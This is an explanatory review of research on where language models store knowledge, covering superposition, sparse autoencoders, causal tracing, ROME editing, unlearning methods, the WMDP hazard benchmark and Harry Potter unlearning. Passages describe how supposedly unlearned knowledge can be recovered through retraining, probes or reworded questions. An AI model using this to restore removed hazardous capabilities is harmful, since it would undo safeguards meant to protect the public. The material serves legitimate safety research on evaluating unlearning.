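# Which dangerous knowledge domains are localized in language models and which are diffuse

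## What "localized" and "diffuse" mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. In doing so, it learns facts about the world, such as who wrote a novel or which enzyme cuts a strand of DNA. The training text also includes virology papers, discussions of toxic chemicals and working software exploits, so the model can help someone who means harm. Many developers would like to remove this dangerous knowledge before they release a model, and how easily they can do so depends on how the model stores it.

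Knowledge is localized if someone can read it, switch it off or change it by acting on a small, specified part of the model, with little effect on the rest. It is diffuse if no such part exists, either because the knowledge is spread across many places or because it shares its places with knowledge that people want to keep. Researchers have studied this for single facts about named people, the fictional world of Harry Potter, and the hazardous domains of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The answer may differ among these, since a model may store which sport an athlete plays quite differently from how to find a flaw in a program.

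### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "she" can include information from a name three sentences back. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is an MLP neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,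 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to each token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. Because it is a sum, it is reasonable to ask what one component contributes. Researchers usually test this by ablation, in which they set the component's output to zero, run the model again and see what it can no longer do.

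Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in its matrices, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for a particular text, and they are gone when the computation ends. "The fact is in layer 12" can mean that the layer's weights store an association, or that the association can be read from the vectors leaving the layer. A developer who wants to delete the fact permanently needs to know which weights store it.

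### Three claims under one word

People who call a piece of knowledge localized may be making any of three claims, each with its own kind of experiment.

Researchers who call a piece of knowledge localized may mean that it can be read from a few units. To test this, an experimenter records the activations of, say, twenty neurons on many sentences and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from those twenty numbers. Researchers may instead mean that switching off a few units removes the knowledge, so that the model fails the target questions but still answers others. Or they may mean that changing a small region of the weights alters the knowledge, so that the model gives a new answer or none, however the question is worded, while its answers about related facts stay the same.

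Finding where information can be read in a model is different from finding which components the model's output depends on. Suppose a model computes the same fact in two places. A probe on either place reads the fact perfectly, yet ablating that place changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. This case is realistic, because Barez and colleagues point out that transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components. They also note that a component with a strong causal effect may account for only a small part of the mechanism. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

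Ablation can also mislead. If an attention head carries a fact from one position to another, removing the head removes the answer, but the weights that produced the fact are intact and a differently worded question may still reach them by another route. A successful edit shows only that the edited region can control the answer. A small change in the last layers could make a model give Rome as the capital of France without changing what the earlier layers hold about Paris. Finding the activations that matter for a fact, for example by causal tracing, also doesn't guarantee that the same location is a good place to edit.

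All three claims are empty unless they limit the number and kind of units involved, because any fact is localized to the whole model. If a model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and its MLPs have four times as many neurons, a common ratio, each MLP has 16,384 neurons and about 134 million weights, or 8,192 weights per neuron. A finding about ten neurons and a finding about one layer both count as localization, though the layer's MLP has more than 1,600 times as many neurons. A claim worth testing therefore needs a stated kind and maximum number of units, a comparison with a random set of the same size, and a specified set of questions to represent the knowledge, since neurons that matter for one phrasing may not matter for another.

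### Five features in two neurons

The choice of units matters as much as their number. Neurons are often the wrong unit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. A feature here is a direction that corresponds to a recognizable concept, and it may involve one neuron or many.

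Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration, in a network small enough to draw. Its input x is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into fewer dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. The network is trained to make x′ resemble x. With five features of differing importance and a two-dimensional middle layer, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity, the share of the time a feature is zero. When features were always active, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five,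 arranged as a pentagon.

An idealized version of that pentagon shows how overlap affects localization. Each feature is a vector of length one, 72 degrees from the next, and feature 1 lies along neuron 1.

| Feature | Angle | Part along neuron 1 | Part along neuron 2 | Squared length left without neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 35% |
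| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 35% |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 90% |

Suppose an experimenter finds feature 1 perfectly aligned with neuron 1 and deletes that neuron. This removes feature 1, but it also removes components of about 0.31, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.31 from the other four features. What remains of features 2 and 3 points the same way along neuron 2, so a weak feature 2 looks the same as a strong feature 3. The ablation therefore makes feature 1 look mixed up with its neighbours.

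Feature 1 can be completely separated from the other features by deleting a column of W, but not by deleting a neuron. W has two rows, one per neuron, and five columns, one per feature. Deleting neuron 1 removes a row, which holds one number from every feature. Deleting column 1 removes only the two numbers that write feature 1 into the middle layer, so the other four vectors keep their lengths and angles. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses this toy network to test a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms, treats each column as one mechanism because a column matters only when its feature is active. In real language models, however, nobody has labeled which column belongs to which feature.

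Because the five directions overlap, an active feature also produces readings for absent ones. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the middle layer's readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the two small positive ones, leaving 0.69 for feature 1 and zero elsewhere. (Slightly longer vectors would restore the lost strength.) If features 1 and 3 are active together, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50, and the strongest is for feature 2, which is absent.

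The arrangement pays only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is active one time in ten, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, they coincide in 81%. Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off as two competing terms in the training loss. For a version of the network without ReLU the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

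where Wᵢ is the vector of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, and it grows as their vectors overlap. Without ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With ReLU, negative interference costs nothing as long as one feature is active at a time, and the balance tips towards packing more in.

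Features in a vector of several thousand numbers can also overlap much less than those in the two-dimensional pentagon. A space of n dimensions has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Most concepts are rare in text, too. Few tokens relate to Martin Luther King, an example from Elhage and colleagues, and fewer still relate to reconstructing a virus.

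How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, we would expect some neurons to respond to unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also arise in networks with at least one neuron per feature. Either way, the absence of a single neuron that carries a piece of knowledge is only weak evidence that the knowledge is diffuse, since it may lie along one direction that combines a thousand neurons.

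### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns an activation vector into a list several times as long, nearly all of it zeros. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero entry. Standard training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the entries, and the penalty keeps most entries at zero. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts on which it is largest. SAEs have yielded millions of features from large models, and many respond to one concept far more cleanly than any neuron does.

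The collection of directions, called the dictionary, is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur, but rare or context-dependent ones vary, which makes hazardous knowledge harder to study because it is presumably rare in ordinary text. The features also depend on the SAE's size. A small SAE may have one feature for "bank", where a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. A general feature may also fail to fire because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" if "short" has its own feature.

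These symptoms arise because, when the directions in a dictionary overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of them can add up to the same vector, and the activations alone are not enough to determine which combination is the true one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating an SAE's features as "one valid approximate decomposition". If a study reports that a domain takes up two hundred features, that number depends partly on the SAE. Intervention provides better evidence. If ablating the features removes the domain from the model's answers, activating them produces it, and neither step disturbs much else, the features are useful for controlling the domain, even if another dictionary would have divided it differently.

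### Spread and entanglement

Diffuse knowledge comes in two kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Knowledge is spread when a model stores it in many places. If a model stored each London Underground station in a few neurons that served no other purpose, someone removing the Underground from the model would have to find the neurons for more than 250 stations. Stopping at fifty would leave most of the knowledge in place, but deleting all of those neurons would harm nothing else.

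Entanglement means that unwanted and wanted knowledge use the same parameters or representations. For example, growing a dangerous bacterium and growing brewer's yeast require much the same sterile handling. A model might store that technique in one compact place, where it is easy to find and delete, but deleting it would remove knowledge needed to grow the yeast as well as the bacterium.

An experimenter can distinguish spread knowledge from entangled knowledge by deleting progressively more of the model and measuring performance on the target knowledge and on everything else. If small deletions leave the target score intact, large ones lower it, and the other score holds steady throughout, the knowledge is spread. If both scores fall together from the start, the knowledge is entangled, and deleting more only does more damage. Most real cases will show some of both.

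In the pentagon example, deleting a neuron made feature 1 look entangled with all the other features, but deleting a column showed that it was not. Some apparent entanglement therefore comes from the tool, and a better tool would remove it. The sterile technique is a harder case because it is a single piece of knowledge with two uses, and no choice of units will divide it. Developers can also try to determine during training where knowledge is stored. Gradient routing, for example, lets texts from a chosen domain update only designated parameters.

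### Removing knowledge, and testing whether it is gone

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Most methods need a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. Training pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set and preserves that behaviour on the retain set. A method called RMU, for instance, does this to the model's internal activations. The hard part is keeping adjacent knowledge, the harmless material close to the target, such as medicine beside hazardous biology. Unlearning can miss some of the target if that knowledge is spread through the model, or remove adjacent knowledge too if the two are entangled.

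Most researchers measure the first kind of failure with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

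A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge one level below it. In biology, Li and colleagues want a model to keep general facts, such as the role of mitochondria, and to lose recipes for weapons, and they ask about the expert-level virology in between. Some questions cover precursors of the dangerous knowledge, such as research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the design of new ones. Others cover neighbouring knowledge, near the boundary of what is safe to publish, or components, such as the payload and trigger mechanism of a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues expect that a model without this intermediate knowledge will also lack the most dangerous knowledge. They tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public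 questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy in biology, but the check did not cover chemistry or cybersecurity.

Researchers usually measure the damage to other knowledge with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-option multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge in 57 subjects. A model can lose all its knowledge of virology with little change in its average score, because the average also covers subjects like history, law and mathematics. It is therefore more informative to check the scores for the subjects closest to the targeted knowledge, such as virology and computer security.

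Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so results on both tests should be compared with that baseline. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 65% corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, and a score of 45% to about 27%. A model that starts at 65% in one domain and 45% in another can lose 40 points in the first before it reaches 25%, but only 20 in the second, so the same drop in points means proportionally more removal in the second. Small differences near 25% mean little because luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by about two points on a set of 400 questions. A score well under 25% would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid right answers only if it can still somehow recognize them.

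A high score is limited evidence that a model is dangerous. As Li and colleagues observe, a model may have the separate pieces of knowledge but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. It may also answer some questions by eliminating wrong options, which takes no expertise. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, which is a fair inference for a model that nobody has tampered with but a less safe one after unlearning. The standard scoring takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable, so a method that only disrupts the last step between knowledge and letter would appear to work as well as one that erased the knowledge. For that reason, Li and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of their unlearned models. Another check is to train the model a little further and measure how quickly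 it recovers the correct answers. If it needs only a few examples, this suggests that the weights held the knowledge all along.

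## Facts about named people and places

The best-known claims that language models store knowledge in compact locations concern single facts about named things, such as a landmark's city or an athlete's sport. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), and one short prompt can test it. If anything in a model is localized, these facts should be, so they are a natural standard for judging whole domains. The first experiments suggested that such facts are tightly localized, but later ones suggest that they are considerably less so.

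### Tracing one fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages the model's view of a subject and then repairs the computation one piece at a time to see which piece brings the answer back. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", it continues with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes three runs:

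1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves the vector at every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is strong enough to hide which landmark the prompt is about, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the clean vector and lets the rest of the computation continue.

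The effect of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run for a nearly identical prompt. A single vector that raised the probability back to 0.5 would have an effect of about 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a vector recovers the answer.

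Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect at this early site was the new finding, since large effects from vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers are unsurprising when the model is about to produce its answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLPs' contribution at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

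Meng and colleagues then restored clean vectors while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the answer must depend on how the middle MLPs process the subject's name. Holding attention in its corrupted state did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that encodes the subject and add the subject's stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

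### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Tracing works on activations, so Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the weights hold the fact. ROME changes a single matrix, W, which is the second of the two matrices in one layer's MLP, and treats it as a table of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v = Wk is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream.

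To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* by averaging the neuron activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records how strongly neurons are active together. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. For another subject with key k, the output moves by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. This ratio is close to zero if the two keys have little in common. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million weights, less than 1% of the model. The edit changes nearly all of them, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the change.

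Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they wrote for the purpose, each with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. These are the results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL:

| | False answer beats true one, original prompt | Same, paraphrased prompt | True answer beats false one, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
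| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the location tracing had identified.

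An edit counts as successful if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, so a high score does not mean that the model has lost the true answer. Each edit also works in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Tracing does not say where to edit

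Hase and colleagues tested whether the match that Meng and colleagues found between tracing and editing, using averages over many facts, also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better the more strongly the fact traces to the edited layer.

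A stronger tracing effect did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at a layer between 4 and 9 still changed them.

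ROME's success scores in GPT-J may be a weak test of tracing, because they average above 96% at every tested layer except the last and so leave little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried other editing goals, including the one closest to unlearning, where the edit lowers the probability of the true answer without replacing it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these combinations.

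The objection does not challenge the general account of recall. Hase and colleagues accept that early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token play a special role in recalling facts, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a computation, while editing depends on where a change can override it. Because the residual stream is a sum, a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what several others have added.

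### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

Removing a fact is different from overriding it, so removal could depend on location even if editing does not. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which the model had to forget. They used three published localization methods to pick the 10% of value vectors most relevant to the forget set. A value vector is the vector that one MLP neuron writes into the residual stream when it is active. They then restricted unlearning to the selected vectors and compared the results with unlearning in a random 10%. The random choice gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, though the margins were often small.

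The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model first on the retain set, then on the forget set, updating only a random 10% of the value vectors in the second step so that what the model learned about those authors had to be stored there. Then they unlearned the forget set twice, once in that region and once in a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, no difference between the two regions was close to statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). For one method on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 in the region where the forget set was stored and 0.625 in the other.

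Training can apparently make a region of the model cancel facts that the region never held. This is enough if only the model's output matters, and the scores in this comparison depend on that output. But a cancelled fact may still be in the weights, and further training could expose it. Studies that retrain the model or examine its internals reach a different conclusion.

### Where the model looks a fact up

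*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods for locating facts focus on the wrong stage of recall. Recall has at least two stages. MLPs first look up the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and later components extract the relevant property and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to favour the extraction stage, which many facts share. Changing that stage leaves the property in the residual stream, so the model can still retrieve it when the question is worded differently.

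Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Then, to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, they fine-tuned either these MLPs or an equally large set of components found by causal tracing.

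Both kinds of edit worked on the prompt used in training. Only the lookup edit carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy for the new sport was more than 40 points above that of any other choice of components. When the edited models were retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half, those edited by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost facts, and those edited at the lookup stage about 20%. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

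This is the best evidence that location matters for removing facts, but the retraining test was informative only for this one task. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned anything, regardless of where they had been edited. When Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf, which is closer to removing a domain than changing 64 unrelated athletes is, most choices of components did about equally well. The lookup stage is also only coarsely localized, since it consists of whole MLPs, and Guo and colleagues describe it as more diffuse than the extraction stage.

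### Planting facts in known weights

Nobody knows which weights store a real fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the weights in advance. They further trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal records of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random. A group's records could update only its own weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

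After unlearning, one can check which weights changed. The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' region shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that knows the region and may change nothing else. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME that edits a few early layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains against the unwanted answers without choosing a region. For email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

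| Method | Localization score | Forget-set answer tokens still correct | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

MemFlex forgets as much as the oracle and its MMLU score drops no further, but it does more harm to the records it should keep. It gives the correct answers about people in the retain set a probability close to zero, against 99.9% for the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned models on the records of other invented people, then questioned the models repeatedly about the forgotten people. MemFlex and AlphaEdit revealed a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO revealed fewer, and the oracle revealed the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted extraction as well as the oracle did.

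The near-chance scores partly reflect the experiment's design. There is no reason to expect natural training to scatter a person's details across random single weights, and methods that work on whole layers or modules are poorly suited to isolating such weights. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the region, because the oracle uses a different training objective from the other methods. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by applying the same objective to a wrong region. They found no advantage for the right region, but they judged success by the model's outputs. Together with Guo and colleagues' retraining test, these results suggest that the right location matters little for suppressing a fact but more for preventing its recovery. An experiment that combined the wrong-region control with retraining would settle the question.

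LACUNA also gives a rough idea of how many weights such facts need. With 1% or 2% of the weights for each group of about 200 people, neither model memorized the records to a usable degree. The smallest share that worked was 5%.

### One fact, several ways to ask

So far, a fact has been a single thing that a model either has or lacks. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested that assumption by asking for the same fact in different ways, including open questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and task they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches for every attention head and MLP neuron in the model. The training looked for a small set of components that met three conditions:

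- Without these components, the model fails the fact on that task.
- When the prompt hides the subject behind placeholder letters, pasting in the components' activations from the intact prompt restores the answer.
- Neither step affects other facts on the same task, or the same fact on other tasks.

They found such sets in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 7B, on tasks about the official languages of countries, switching off the set for one task cut accuracy on that task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task, and changed no other result by more than 8%. They first barred the sets for different tasks from sharing components. Without that rule, the sets still shared only about 5% of their neurons.

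Elhelo and colleagues did not see the effects expected if the model had one store for each fact and a separate reader for each task. In that case, switching off a reader would impair every fact on that task, and switching off a store would impair that fact on every task. However, their search rewarded sets that left other tasks unaffected, so it shows that separable sets exist but doesn't rule out a shared part that the masks left out. They also note that a set need not contain everything the model uses for the fact.

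Without using masks, Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B through 105 training checkpoints. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model already knew a fact in one form and was competent at a second task, but got the fact wrong on that second task. Facts it could pick out in multiple choice carried over especially poorly to tasks where it had to produce the answer. An unlearning method that lowers the multiple-choice score on WMDP may therefore leave the model able to answer open questions about the same facts.

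Switching off a task's own components reduces accuracy less when the model reasons in writing before it answers. When Gemma 2 9B named the countries of landmarks, direct answers lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy, while answers after written reasoning lost only 12% to 30%. Switching off components belonging to another task hurt answers after reasoning more than direct answers. The model seems to retrieve the fact in more than one way when it reasons in writing.

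### Switching off twenty experts

All the models above are dense, so every weight helps process every token. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. These models often answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked the same question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router selected more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They excluded the first and last layers and any expert that was active on many different questions, since those probably handle language or answer format.

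Bandarkar and colleagues studied two models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have about 6,000 experts each. Switching off around 20 experts, chosen separately for each question, made the models fail more than 40% of the questions they had answered correctly. Those 20 are only 0.3% of the experts, but they contain roughly 90 million weights in Qwen and 350 million in GLM. The models still answered the remaining questions correctly, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge is stored redundantly and is widely dispersed. Their method works only on facts that the model gets wrong in some languages. They expect such facts to be easier to disrupt, so a fact as familiar as the capital of France would probably be harder to remove.

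### What the comparison can fairly mean

"As localized as a named entity" is a modest standard. It means that an experimenter can act on a small part of the model, often under 1% of its weights, and make the model fail one kind of question about one subject while scores on most other questions change by a few points. It doesn't mean that the fact is stored in only one place. Other regions can override it, and other forms of the question can still retrieve it. The removals that held up best under further training changed either whole MLPs or, in LACUNA, single weights scattered across the model. The LACUNA experimenters could find those weights only because they had chosen them beforehand.

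To claim that a hazardous domain meets this standard, researchers should therefore show more than a low score after a small intervention. They should also show that intervening on a random region of the same size lowers the score less, that the model still fails when the questions take another form, and that retraining on part of the material does not restore the rest.

Comparing a domain with a single fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, also requires accounting for size, because a domain like virology contains many thousands of facts. If 200 invented people need more than 2% of a model's weights, even under the artificial conditions of LACUNA, a domain could take up a large share of a model without being more diffuse per fact than a list of athletes. It would be fairer to compare a domain with a body of knowledge of similar size about named people and places, such as a fictional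 world.

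## A fictional world: Harry Potter

The seven Harry Potter novels describe more than a thousand characters, places, objects and events, and the relations among them. At first sight, no domain seems easier to remove from a model. Words like Hogwarts and Quidditch rarely occur outside it, so the relevant sentences are easy to identify. Little other knowledge depends on it, since a model trained without any text about Quidditch could still explain football. It is also clear which books belong in a forget set, whereas nobody can list every text from which a model learned virology.

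Harry Potter's fame makes knowledge of it more diffuse. Reviews, summaries and fan discussions repeat the same facts in many wordings, and even a slight hint in a prompt can make a model write about wizards.

### Replacing Harry with Jon

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, write as if it had never read the books. The obvious approach is to train the model against each next word of the text, but this goes wrong in two ways. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's grasp of introductions. When the text names Harry's best friends, lowering "Ron" just promotes "Hermione". The model needs a different word to predict, namely the one that a model ignorant of the books would choose. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction, and they produced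 it for every token of the books in three steps:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and on about a million tokens of synthetic text about them. This reinforced model drifts towards Harry Potter without being prompted to, for example by continuing "The scar on his" with "forehead". If a word scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original, it probably has something to do with the books.
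2. They had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, list the distinctive terms in passages of the text and propose a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, Quidditch became Skyball and Harry became Jon. They then ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its predictions.
3. They combined the two sets of predictions and fine-tuned the original model on the untranslated books, with the combined predictions as targets in place of the true next words.

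The combination in the third step is

v_generic = v_translated − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_translated)

where each v is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, and α is 5. The token with the highest resulting score becomes the target. Suppose the model gives "Ron" a score of 8 and "her" a score of 7 on the translated text, and the reinforced model gives them 11 and 7. The score for "Ron" drops to 8 − 5 × 3 = −7, "her" stays at 7, and the model learns to write "her".

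The method needed both the reinforced model and the dictionary. The reinforced model alone did little, because the original model already gives "Ron" a probability close to 1 in many places, and further training barely raises the score. The dictionary alone could suppress the books as thoroughly as the two together, but it reduced general ability more. It also created contradictions, such as Harry saying "Hi, my name is Jon", which Eldan and Russinovich reduced by leaving repeated names out of the training loss.

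Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts about the books and scored the completions for familiarity with them. Typical fantasy themes counted a fifth as much as details unique to the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model generated a description of a British actor, writer and director.

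Eldan and Russinovich also found leaks. When listing famous fictional schools, the model still named Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a series called "Harry Hex". It could also still supply the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They considered the leaked knowledge Wikipedia-level and suspected it came from material about the series that their forget set did not cover. They released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

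### What the model still knew

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the unlearned model with eight kinds of evaluation. The model always had a lower familiarity score than the original, even with prompts in Spanish and Russian, so the training had changed more than its response to particular English sentences. But this score is unusually favorable to the method, because a completion needs words from the books to score highly and the method trains the model to avoid exactly those words.

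Lynch and colleagues got very different results from 1,239 trivia questions, which they wrote with GPT-4's help. When the unlearned model only had to choose between two answers, most of the gap between it and the original model disappeared. In short written answers, it did slightly better than the original. Probes on the residual stream identified the right answers to the easier questions as accurately as in the original model, and almost as accurately for the harder ones. Further training on excerpts restored most of the lost familiarity.

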